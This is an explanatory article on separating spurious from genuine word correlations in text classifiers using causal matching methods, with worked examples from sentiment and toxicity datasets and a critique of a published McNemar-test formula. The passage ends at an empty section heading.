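# Telling spurious from genuine word correlations in text classifiers by counterfactual matching

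## What is a spurious word correlation, and how could matching expose it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or non-toxic for an online comment. It learns from examples labelled by people, and it picks up any word that tends to accompany one label, whatever the word means. Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, so a classifier of film reviews may come to treat his name as a sign of a positive review. This correlation is spurious because changing only the name would not change the review's correct label. The correlation between "wonderful" and the positive label is genuine because the word itself is evidence that the reviewer liked the film, other things being equal.

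Both examples come from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which proposes matching as a way to tell such words apart. Matching is a technique from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened had something been different. To test a word, a researcher takes texts that contain it, looks for otherwise similar texts that don't, and compares the labels.

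### What a word's coefficient measures

The problem is easiest to see in a simple classifier, a logistic regression on a bag of words. The "bag" is a list of counts. For a vocabulary of V words, each text becomes a row of numbers x₁, …, x_V, where x_w is the number of times word w occurs; word order drops out. Every word has a coefficient θ_w. The classifier multiplies each count by its coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

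P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_V x_V))

A sum of zero gives a probability of one half. Each further occurrence of word w, with all other counts fixed, adds θ_w to the logarithm of the odds. If θ_w is 1, each occurrence therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, enough to move a review from an even chance of being positive to 73 percent. Training picks the coefficients that best fit the labelled examples. A large positive coefficient means that the word helped to predict the positive label in those examples, given the other words, but it doesn't show why the word helped.

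Wang and Culotta fitted a classifier of this kind to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with large negative coefficients included "boring" and "failure", but also "heavy" and "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. The coefficient of "seagal" was larger in magnitude than that of "failure", so no cut-off on size would have sorted these words correctly. A large coefficient only makes a word a candidate word, one worth testing. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, reported a similar result for patients' reviews of doctors, where "said" correlated more strongly with a negative label than "horrible" did. Patients tended to write "said" when recounting their dealings with office staff, which they mostly did to complain.

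In toxicity detection, the spuriously correlated words are often names for groups of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of comments overall. About a tenth of the comments in their test sample were toxic; if the same held for the training data, well over half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". It was a neural network that could take context into account, unlike a bag-of-words model, but its training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

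Some researchers use the term "spurious correlation" more broadly. *UNMASK* (2026) applies it to any attribute a and label y for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). If the attribute is the presence of a word, "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both meet this definition, so it can't separate genuine correlations from spurious ones. The paper also usefully distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it, since a trained model may use only some of the correlations in its data. Matching, as described below, compares the labels that people gave to texts, so it tests the data rather than a model's reliance on it.

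### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled texts that they held back at random from the training data. Because both sets come from the same source, a correlation between Spielberg's name and praise in the training data also appears in the test data, so a classifier that relies on the name scores well.

Dixon and colleagues' experiment shows how little such a test can reveal. They trained a second classifier on the same comments plus 4,620 harmless passages, chosen so that identity terms no longer appeared mainly in toxic text. They then compared the two classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the ordinary held-out comments, the original classifier reached 0.960 and the second 0.959. The change showed up only on a set of 77,000 sentences that the researchers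 made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. On those sentences, differences between terms in the rate of false alarms were 29 percent smaller for the second classifier.

This hidden reliance causes errors once the data shift, for instance when Spielberg makes a bad film. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, affecting 0.3 percent of the training set, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. On negative test reviews with their original names, the model was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 33 percent when the "good" actor's name was swapped in and rose to 87 percent with the "bad" actor's name. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a different model and planted names in more of the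 reviews, 5 percent. Accuracy was 87 percent when the name agreed with the label and 57 percent when it conflicted with it.

Splitting the test texts into a majority and a minority group shows how a spurious correlation harms a classifier's accuracy. The majority group contains texts in which the correlation points to the right label, such as positive reviews that mention Spielberg. The minority group contains texts in which it points to the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention him. Wang and Culotta adapted the idea from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which forms a group for every pairing of a label with a spurious attribute and evaluates a model by its performance on its worst group. Suppose 100 test reviews mention Spielberg, 90 of them positive, and a classifier calls all 100 positive. Its accuracy is 90 percent overall, 100 percent in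 the majority group and zero in the minority group.

Training tends to widen this gap. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a standard classifier can use the spurious feature to fit the majority examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then contribute little error, so further training does little to make the model learn anything better, and it memorises the remaining minority examples.

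Even without a shift, the errors can fall unfairly on some people. In 2024, seven years after Dixon and colleagues' paper, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). One test changed only the identity term in a sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher for hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences with a term for the dominant group. The likely source is again the data. In one public collection the team used, 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. Developers had known of the bias for years. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early and a later version of Perspective API, one of the audited services, and found that the bias around identity terms had shrunk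 but not disappeared.

Spurious words also make explanations less useful. People often inspect a classifier's most important words to learn what drives its decisions or the opinions in the texts. When Paul ranked words in the doctor reviews with a standard test of correlation, "told" came first and "said" fifth, so a clinic that took the list at face value would learn very little about its doctors.

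### The vocabulary of causal inference, applied to text

Hartmann and colleagues could swap a word and immediately see the result, because a moderation service will score any sentence. But in a labeled dataset, nobody knows what label a review would have received if its author had left out one word. Medical researchers likewise can't know how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Paul applied the terms of clinical trials to text, and the table extends his mapping.

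| Term | In a drug trial | In text classification | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a patient | a text | i |
| Treatment | taking the drug | containing the word | T = 1 (T = 0 without it) |
| Outcome | recovery or not | the label | Y |
| Covariates | age, earlier health | the remaining words | X |
| Potential outcomes | recovery with and without the drug | the label with and without the word | Y(1), Y(0) |

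It is debatable what it would mean for a word to "cause" a label, but we can define the word's effect arithmetically without settling that. Let Y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. (Wang and Culotta use 1 and −1, which doubles every difference.) The effect of the word in text i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), the label with the word minus the label without it. We observe only Yᵢ(1) if the text contains the word, and only Yᵢ(0) if it doesn't. This is why Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes estimating causal effects as a missing-data problem.

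Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers estimate averages. The average treatment effect, or ATE, covers all texts:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, covers only the texts that contain the word:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

The ATE and ATT can differ substantially when a word's effect depends on context. For example, "unpredictable" is usually praise when it describes a film's plot but criticism when it describes a car's steering. Suppose the word raises the share of positive labels by 40 points in film reviews and lowers it by 40 points in car reviews. If the collection is half film reviews and half car reviews, and 90 percent of the texts containing the word are about films, the ATE is zero, while the ATT is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40, or 32 points. Wang and Culotta average over sentences that contain the word, so they compute an ATT, although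 they call it the average treatment effect.

The obvious way to estimate either quantity is to subtract the share of positive labels among texts without the word from the share among texts with it. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) explain in *Text and Causal Inference* that confounders bias this estimate. A confounder here is something that influences both whether a word appears and which label the text has. Paul's example is "drive-thru" in restaurant reviews. The word is neutral, but it appears mostly in reviews of fast-food restaurants, which get poor ratings. The following invented numbers for 200 reviews show the bias.

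| Positive reviews | With "drive-thru" | Without "drive-thru" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurants | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Other restaurants | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All restaurants | 32 of 90 (36%) | 78 of 110 (71%) |

Over all restaurants, the word seems to lower the figure by 35 percentage points, but it makes no difference within either type of restaurant. Matching was built to remove this problem, which is called confounding. Spurious correlations can also arise in other ways, and Grunenwald and colleagues separate out features that the label itself generates and correlations that come from how somebody selected the texts.

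### Two assumptions

Comparing like with like, as the rows of the table do, recovers the effect of a word only under certain conditions. One is that there is no unmeasured confounding:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption is that, among texts whose remaining words are the same, the presence of the tested word is unrelated to the labels those texts would have had with it and without it. A dataset of reviews may have no column for the type of restaurant, but words such as "burger" and "fries" can stand in for it. Stuart notes that adjusting for measured variables also adjusts for unmeasured ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. The assumption is less plausible for short texts. The label of "this is Spielberg's latest" depends on the reviewer's opinion of the film, which the remaining words don't indicate.

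The other condition is overlap, also known as positivity:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x

Overlap requires similar contexts to occur both with and without the word, where a context is the text around the word. It nearly fails for "Angeles" in "a detective in Los Angeles", because hardly anything else follows "Los" in such a sentence. When overlap fails, no comparison is available, however large the difference in labels. The ATT needs weaker independence and overlap assumptions than the ATE. Its only missing quantity is Y(0) for texts that contain the word, so it requires only that Y(0) be independent of T given X and that P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1.

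Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, show how the assumptions turn an unobservable average into an observable one. For a = 1 (word present) or a = 0 (word absent),

E[Y(a)] = E_X[E[Y(a) | X]] = E_X[E[Y(a) | X, T = a]] = E_X[E[Y | X, T = a]]

The first equality averages within each kind of text and then across kinds. The next follows from the absence of unmeasured confounding, which lets the texts with T = a represent all texts with the same X. The last needs overlap, so that such texts exist, and consistency, which means that the label observed under T = a is the potential outcome Y(a). Consistency requires "with the word" and "without the word" each to mean one definite thing. In the restaurant example, X is the type of restaurant, and each type supplies half of the reviews. The adjusted share of positive labels is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80%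 = 55% with "drive-thru", and the same sum gives 55% without it, so the estimated effect is zero.

### How a match fills in the missing label

Real texts rarely fall into two neat types, and hardly any two share all their remaining words. Matching replaces "the same X" with "the most similar X in the data". Consider an invented sentence from a positive review:

"A gripping thriller from Spielberg that never lets up."

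Its label with the name is known: Y(1) = 1. Its label without the name, Y(0), is missing. Suppose that the collection also contains this sentence, again from a positive review:

"A gripping thriller from Kowalski that never lets up."

The two sentences have identical contexts. If nothing outside the context influences both the choice of name and the label, the second sentence's label is a reasonable guess at the label the first would have received without "Spielberg". The second sentence is then the counterfactual match of the first, meaning the most similar text in the data that lacks the tested word. Using its label in place of the missing one gives an estimated effect of 1 − 1 = 0.

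A single pair proves little, since a reviewer might have disliked the Kowalski film for reasons of his own. The estimate for a word is therefore an average over many pairs. If n texts contain the word and m(i) is the match of text i, the estimated ATT is

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Y_m(i))

Methods pick the match in different ways, for example by comparing the contexts directly or by comparing each text's estimated probability of containing the word, but they all need a close match. If the nearest sentence without the name had been "a gripping thriller until its botched final hour", from a negative review, the subtraction would have given 1 − 0 = 1. The method would have attributed that difference to "Spielberg" when it came from the botched ending.

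## What would it mean for a word to cause a label?

The difference Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) defines a number for any word, but it doesn't specify what has to change in the text or whose label responds. Paul imagined someone who can read a restaurant review as a bag of words and has judged one such bag to be neutral or even mildly positive. If "terrible" is added to the bag, the reader may well change the label to negative, but it is hard to think of any bag whose sentiment would change if "drive-thru" were added. In this sense "terrible" causes a negative label and "drive-thru" doesn't. Paul offered this only as a conceptual model, conceding that most real documents can't be read so cleanly and that causality fits document classification less naturally than it fits other tasks.

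Wang and Culotta apply a similar test to sentences. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be "a determining factor in assigning a label to a sentence". More concretely, they ask how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced it.

Replacing a word differs slightly from adding one, because the word's effect is always relative to the words that could have stood in its place. In "the acting is wonderful", replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" makes the sentence negative, replacing it with "superb" keeps it positive, and deleting it leaves a fragment that expresses no opinion. In matching, the substitutes come from the data, and some are odd. One of Wang and Culotta's pairs matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one.

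### A reader's judgement, an author's rating and a model's prediction

Both tests assume that a reader sees the text and then picks a label. Some datasets are labelled this way. For the Wikipedia comments that Wang and Culotta used, up to ten people rated each comment, and the share who found it toxic became its score. Here a word's effect is its effect on the raters' judgement, which researchers could measure directly by showing one group of raters the original comment and another group the same comment with the word changed.

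Star ratings are different. In Paul's collection of doctor reviews, the patients themselves scored their doctors on knowledge, staff, helpfulness and punctuality. Paul averaged the four scores and labeled a review positive if the average was 4 or above and negative if it was 2 or below. Deleting the word "horrible" from a finished review would not change the scores the patient had already given. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) state the general rule that changing a cause may change its effect, but changing an effect does not change its cause. They classify review sentiment as a task in which the label causes the text. If they are right, and we take Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) literally as the result of editing a finished review, it is zero for every word.

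What remains is the word's value as evidence. Write w for the presence of the word and c for its context. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of a positive label:

P(Y = 1 | w, c) / P(Y = 0 | w, c) = [P(w | Y = 1, c) / P(w | Y = 0, c)] × [P(Y = 1 | c) / P(Y = 0 | c)]

The fraction in the first square brackets compares how often satisfied and dissatisfied reviewers use the word in that context. Suppose satisfied reviewers write "wonderful" there 10 percent of the time and dissatisfied ones 1 percent, and that half of the reviews with this context are positive. Then 91 percent of the reviews with the word are positive, against 48 percent of those without it. Matching would find this difference of 43 percentage points even though no edit to a review would have changed its rating, because the matched rating comes from a different author, who actually wrote the sentence without the word.

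By the same reasoning, "Spielberg" is evidence of a good rating if his films are better than average. In a sentence like "this is Spielberg's latest", the rest of the sentence doesn't state the reviewer's opinion, so matching can't remove that evidence.

Some reviewers choose a rating only after they have written the review. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish writers who rate first and then justify the rating from writers who set out the pros and cons and then arrive at one. For the second group, a word could in principle influence the rating. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how common each order is. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a review and checked whether the rating was closer to the average of all sentences or to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. They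 took a rating closer to the overall average as a sign of deliberation, with the text coming first. They took a rating closer to the other average as a sign of a snap judgement, because people who judge an experience quickly tend to remember its peak and its end. By this measure, the text came first in 56 percent of Yelp reviews, 54 percent of Amazon reviews and 39 percent of app reviews. These figures are weak evidence, because the method has to assign every review to one order or the other and nobody observed the reviewers writing. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that checking would require finding the people who wrote the reviews in long-established datasets and asking them.

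A word's effect on a trained model's prediction is a separate quantity. *UNMASK* measures it by editing a feature out of a text and recording the change in the model's probability for the label. The effect may be large for "Spielberg", which no human reader would react to strongly, or absent for a word that readers find decisive.

Matching tests the data rather than the model, so it can address only readers' judgements and authors' ratings. It comes closest to estimating a causal effect when raters supplied the labels. Raters see only the text, so anything that influences a rating must be in the text or in the rater, and matching on the complete text leaves little room for hidden confounders. When the labels are authors' own ratings, matching estimates how much evidence the word provides about the rating, and the author's actual experience remains a possible confounder.

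The datasets in this study blur this division. Wang and Culotta split comments and Kindle book reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the label of the whole text, so the rest of the text could affect a sentence's label without appearing in its context. When they checked 500 of the Kindle sentences by hand, their judgement agreed with the label based on the author's star rating for 484, but all 500 contained a word that signalled sentiment, which made agreement more likely.

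### Why the causal direction matters

The direction of causation also matters to anyone who wants a classifier to ignore a word. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the prediction. Ordinary data can't confirm this, because each text exists in only one version. But an invariant classifier's predictions must follow certain statistical patterns, and Veitch and colleagues proved that these depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

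Their example of text causing a label is the "helpful" vote that shoppers give a product review after reading it. Let f(X) be the prediction and Z the feature that should not matter, here the review's sentiment. Suppose that book buyers write warmer reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily, so that sentiment and votes correlate through the type of product. An invariant classifier then satisfies

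f(X) ⊥ Z

which means that its predictions have the same distribution for warm and for hostile reviews. When the label causes the text, as with star ratings, the condition becomes

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

and the distributions need to agree only among texts with the same label. Spielberg's name shows why. Reviews that mention him contain more praise, because his films are rated higher. A classifier that ignores the name and reads the praise will rightly give those reviews higher scores on average. Its scores for reviews with and without the name should agree only within the positive reviews and within the negative ones. (If the text causes the label but the correlation comes from how somebody selected the data, this second condition can apply there too.)

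To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, with a penalty for departing from one condition or the other. In one experiment they attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and "a" so that the suffixes correlated with the star rating. Switching the suffixes flipped 1.4 percent of predictions with the penalty that suited the causal direction, and at least 2.8 percent with the unsuitable one, which also greatly reduced accuracy when it produced strong invariance. In another experiment, the classifier had to predict a product's category regardless of the review's sentiment, and the unsuitable penalty made it more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

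The direction also affects how well an estimate applies to new data. Grunenwald and colleagues note that when the label causes the text, P(X | Y) can stay the same while the share of positive texts varies between datasets. P(Y | X) must then vary too, and a classifier required to be strictly invariant may be unable to adjust. A matched comparison also depends on the share of positive texts. If 90 percent of the reviews in the "wonderful" example were positive instead of half, the shares with and without the word would be 99 and 89 percent. The difference would shrink from 43 points to 10, even though reviewers used the word exactly as before.

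### Should any single word predict the label?

Most researchers who write about spurious correlations don't define them causally. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; journal version 2026) surveys 287 papers and finds a causal definition in 12. Researchers far more often objected that a correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or isn't what a person would use (53). Some papers are counted under several of these objections. The objections can conflict. If Spielberg made only good films for another thirty years, his name would keep predicting good reviews but would still be irrelevant to what any one review says.

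*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest definition, under which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. With two labels, the paper requires P(Y = 1 | word) = 1/2 for every word. It argues that meaning comes from how words combine, so "amazing" can occur in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a metaphor. The paper grants that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and that using it helps a system whose only job is to classify such reviews accurately. But it doesn't count this as understanding, since a system can succeed with the word alone without working out what the sentence means.

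To explain why real datasets break the condition, they imagine a person who draws texts from a perfectly balanced source but discards a fraction r of the negative texts containing "amazing" and draws again. Of every 100 texts drawn with the word, 50 positive and 50(1 − r) negative texts remain, so the share of positive texts is 1/(2 − r). If the person discards half of the negative texts with the word, the share rises to two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way does not lower it.

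Their statistical test assumes the balanced source as its null hypothesis. For a word that occurs n times and has the label in question in a share p̂ of those cases, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. A word with 60 percent positive labels gets a z of 2 if it occurs 100 times and 20 if it occurs 10,000 times, so common words with a slight lean can stand out more than rare words with a strong one. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words as plain as "there", "near", "for" and "to" were among those with the highest scores.

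Like the broad definition in *UNMASK*, the test can't distinguish "wonderful" from "Spielberg". It compares texts containing a word with a fixed benchmark of one half, whereas matching compares them with similar texts that lack the word.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The verb and the adjective alone determine the sentiment. Suppose that diners tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but the correlation is spurious in the usual causal sense because swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes the sentiment.

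Now suppose instead that exactly half of positive sentences and exactly half of negative sentences are negated. "Delicious" appears as often in "was delicious" as in "wasn't delicious", so it doesn't predict the label and satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition. But swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every sentence it appears in. A word can therefore affect the label without predicting it, as well as the reverse. Eisenstein also shows that such an exact balance is unlikely. If people say "was" more often than "wasn't", "delicious" predicts praise even when no one is biased.

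He concludes that the correlations worth removing are those in which a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label. In this sense, "Spielberg" is spurious and "wonderful" is not. Statistics can establish that a word predicts the label, but determining what would happen if the word changed requires a causal model, and therefore some knowledge of the task.

Eisenstein's balanced language is also a problem for matching. Suppose every sentence with "delicious" has a match with "disappointing". The difference in labels is +1 in plain sentences and −1 in negated ones, and since there are equal numbers of each, the average is zero, the same estimate as for a word that never affects the label. Real reviews are seldom so balanced. If one sentence in ten is negated, the average is 0.8.

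Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a different objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Suppose the training data consists of "very good" and "not bad", both labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, as Gardner and colleagues require, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would leave the same problem with triples, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They also doubt that such balance is desirable, because people often have to interpret a remark with little context, and then the usual meaning of a word is their best guide. Gardner and colleagues' condition may therefore suit a test of language understanding, but it is a poor rule for deciding which words a review classifier should use.

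### Words that matter only in combination

Negation is also a problem for the other definitions. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) contrast two examples in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* In the first, "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", a reader can cover the name and still know that the sentence is positive. The second example pairs "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with "The differential will not grow". These sentences contradict each other, but a reader can't tell without seeing the "not". The word is necessary for the label but not sufficient, since many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything.

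Researchers had treated both kinds of word as spurious. The correlation between "not" and contradiction is partly spurious, because people paid to write contradicting sentences often just negate the original, but it is also partly genuine, because negation changes what a sentence implies. To measure the difference, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace a feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated the chance that the label changed at 0.8 for negation and zero for punctuation marks.

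The distinction matters when a developer chooses which words a classifier should ignore. It can safely ignore an irrelevant word, but it needs "not" to interpret negated sentences. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of sentences and then removed information about a single feature from its internal representations. Removing a planted "!!" hardly affected accuracy. Removing the degree of word overlap between the two sentences, which helps determine whether one follows from the other, sharply lowered accuracy on examples where overlap was misleading.

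Their formal definition counts a feature as spurious unless it is sufficient for the label in every context. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of nearly any word. The word "not" is spurious by that standard but genuine by Wang and Culotta's wherever it determines the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite the same word when they call definitions like Wang and Culotta's "somewhat subjective". The disagreement is over the purpose of calling a word spurious or genuine. Someone deciding whether a classifier may rely on a word alone needs to know whether the word is sufficient for the label, while someone deciding whether to delete it needs to know whether its presence ever affects the label.

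### Can a word have one fixed status?

Even a name can affect the label in some sentences. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a review that puts a film "on a similar level as Titanic", where a different title could reverse the judgment. Wang and Culotta's example is "joke", which accompanies praise in a sentence about a humorous man who tells funny jokes but expresses contempt in "This movie is a joke". They use these two sentences to argue against fixed lists of positive and negative words, but the sentences are also a problem for any method that gives each word a single verdict.

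The two uses differ in sign and in whether the word causes the label. If the man told funny stories instead of funny jokes, the sentence would still be praise, because "humorous" and "funny" express the sentiment, so the link between "jokes" and the positive label is spurious. In "This movie is a joke", the word "joke" expresses the whole judgement, and replacing it with "joy" would make the sentence strong praise.

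As with "unpredictable" in reviews of films and cars, the average effect of "joke" depends on the mix of uses in the data. Suppose that matching finds no difference for the harmless use and a difference of −1 for the contemptuous one. In film reviews where 40 percent of the occurrences are contemptuous, the estimated effect is −0.4, and "joke" looks like a genuine negative word. In profiles of comedians where only 5 percent are, the estimate is −0.05, and the word looks spurious. Both estimates are correct for their own texts. A developer who relied on the estimate from the profiles to delete "joke" from a film classifier would remove one of its more useful words.

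## How does matching whole documents test a word?

Matching needs a rule for deciding which texts are alike. This is hard for whole documents, because a two-hundred-word film review almost never has a close match elsewhere in the data. Paul instead estimated, for each word he tested, the probability that each document would contain it, and then paired documents with similar probabilities.

### One score per document

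This probability is the propensity score. Paul writes it as

P(w | dᵢ − {w})

where w is the tested word and dᵢ is the set of words in document i. He estimated it with a logistic regression like the sentiment classifier described earlier, except that it predicted the presence of w instead of the label. For "drive-thru", words such as "burger" and "fries" would get large positive coefficients, so reviews of fast-food restaurants would score high whether or not they contained the word. Each word needs its own regression. Paul's film reviews had a vocabulary of 3,124 words even after he dropped those found in fewer than 0.5 percent of reviews, so testing the whole vocabulary took 3,124 regressions.

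One number seems very little to keep from a whole review. But the statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that it is enough to remove confounding on average. Write e(X) for the propensity score of a document whose remaining words are X. Then

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X implies (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | e(X)

To see why, we can group all documents with a score of 0.3 by the labels they would have with and without the word. If X leaves no confounding, every document in each group has a 0.3 chance of containing the word. The word is then equally common in all the groups, so its presence carries no information about the potential labels.

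In the invented restaurant data, fast-food reviews score 0.8, because 80 of the 100 contain "drive-thru", and reviews of other restaurants score 0.1. Pairing reviews with equal scores therefore compares fast-food reviews with each other, which removes the confounding.

The theorem is about averages, so two documents with the same score can still be very different. One doctor review may score high for "said" because it mentions a receptionist, and another because it mentions missing records. A document paired this way is therefore not a counterfactual match, and its label is a poor guess at what its partner's label would have been.

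### From scores to pairs

Paul sorted the documents by score into 100 bins, each 0.01 wide, such as 0.50 to 0.51. For each document with the word, he searched outward from its own bin until he found a bin containing documents without the word, then picked one of those documents at random. Each document without the word could be used only once, which statisticians call matching without replacement. The procedure was also greedy, meaning that each document was given the best partner still available, even if that partner would have been a better match for a later document.

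Matching without replacement leaves some documents without a partner when a word appears in more than half of them. If 60 percent of the documents contain the word, the other 40 percent can supply partners for at most two thirds of those that do.

Paul also required the two scores in a pair to differ by less than τ × SD, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and τ is a number he chose by trial.

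### McNemar's test, and the formula in the paper

Suppose the procedure yields 100 pairs with these labels:

| | Partner without the word is positive | Partner without the word is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Document with the word is positive | 25 | 40 |
| Document with the word is negative | 10 | 25 |

Fifty pairs have equal labels and contribute zero to the estimated effect. Of the other fifty, forty contribute +1 and ten contribute −1, so the estimated ATT is 30/100, or 0.3.

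McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether chance could produce such a difference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the document with the word is positive, and c the number in which only its partner is. If the word made no difference, each pair with differing labels would be like a coin toss. The difference b − c would have a mean of zero and a variance of b + c, which leads to the statistic

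χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 30²/50, or 18. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in 20 and a value of 18 or more about twice in 100,000.

The formula printed in Paul's paper is different:

χ² = (TN − CP)² / (TN + CP)

He defines TN as the number of documents that contain the word and have a negative label, and CP as the number of partners with a positive label. Both counts include pairs whose labels agree. In the table, TN (10 + 25) and CP (25 + 10) are both 35, so the printed statistic is zero for the same pairs that gave 18.

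The printed formula measures whether the paired documents lean positive or negative overall, not whether those with the word differ from those without it. If a pairs have two positive labels and d pairs have two negative ones, then TN = c + d and CP = a + c, so TN − CP = d − a, and b does not appear at all. For "drive-thru", 100 pairs of fast-food reviews in which 30 percent of each side are positive, independently of each other, would give 9 pairs with two positive labels, 49 with two negative ones, and 21 of each mixed kind. The standard statistic would be 0 and the printed one 40²/100, or 16, so the printed formula would flag the association that matching should remove. Restricting it to pairs with differing labels would not help, because TN and CP would then count the same pairs.

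The paper doesn't show which version Paul's code used, and his results don't settle it. A word like "great" would do well on the standard statistic because it expresses praise, and on the printed one because the reviews around it are mostly positive anyway.

Even the standard statistic measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. If 2,600 of 10,000 pairs are of one mixed kind and 2,200 are of the other, the estimated effect is only 0.04, but the statistic is 33. Paul ranked words by this test, so a common word with a slight effect could rank above a rarer word with a large one, as with Gardner and colleagues' z-score.

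### How well the ranking worked

Paul tried the method on 20,000 reviews of doctors from RateMDs.com, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 100,000 product reviews from Amazon, each with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. He also ranked the same words with a chi-squared test, which compares all documents with and without a word and ignores their contexts. He then trained sentiment classifiers on the top 1 percent of words from each ranking, the top 2 percent and so on, and measured each classifier by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive reviews it finds. The area under the curve of F1 against word list size is roughly the average F1 over all sizes. The table gives the area for matching minus the area for chi-squared.

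| Trained on | Tested on doctors | Tested on films | Tested on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +.001 | +.014 | +.030 |
| Films | +.101 | +.067 | +.174 |
| Products | −.005 | +.005 | −.004 |

Matching gained .021 on average on reviews from the training source and .053 on reviews from the other two sources. Paul concluded that it may be particularly good at finding words that carry over to new data. A method for removing spurious words ought to help on new sources, since "drive-thru" stops being useful once the reviews are about doctors. But most of the gain comes from the film classifiers. Without them, the average is .011 on other sources and slightly below zero on the same source.

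On film reviews, matching did worse than chi-squared when the classifier had only a few words to work with. Averaged over lists of one to twenty words, its F1 was .617, against .692 for chi-squared. Its top five words were "great", "excellent", "wonderful", "best" and "love". These are plausibly genuine, but they give a classifier little help in recognising a bad review. As the lists grew, matching overtook chi-squared and reached a higher peak. On reviews of doctors and products, it was ahead from the start.

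The word "said" shows what the adjustment can and can't do. Matching should compare the complaints about office staff in which it appears with other reviews about appointments and paperwork. One of the pairs Paul prints matches a patient who waited over two hours with one whose receptionist found an appointment for the next day. The first review contains "said", is negative and has a score of 0.63, while the second is positive and has a score of 0.50. In another pair, with scores of 0.201 and 0.196, the review containing "said" is positive, so the two pairs cancel. Over the whole collection, though, "said" fell only from fifth place by chi-squared to tenth after matching, out of 2,422 words. Either the scores didn't fully capture the context or, if the code followed the printed formula, the negative contexts kept the word near the top.

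### Two settings that depend on each other

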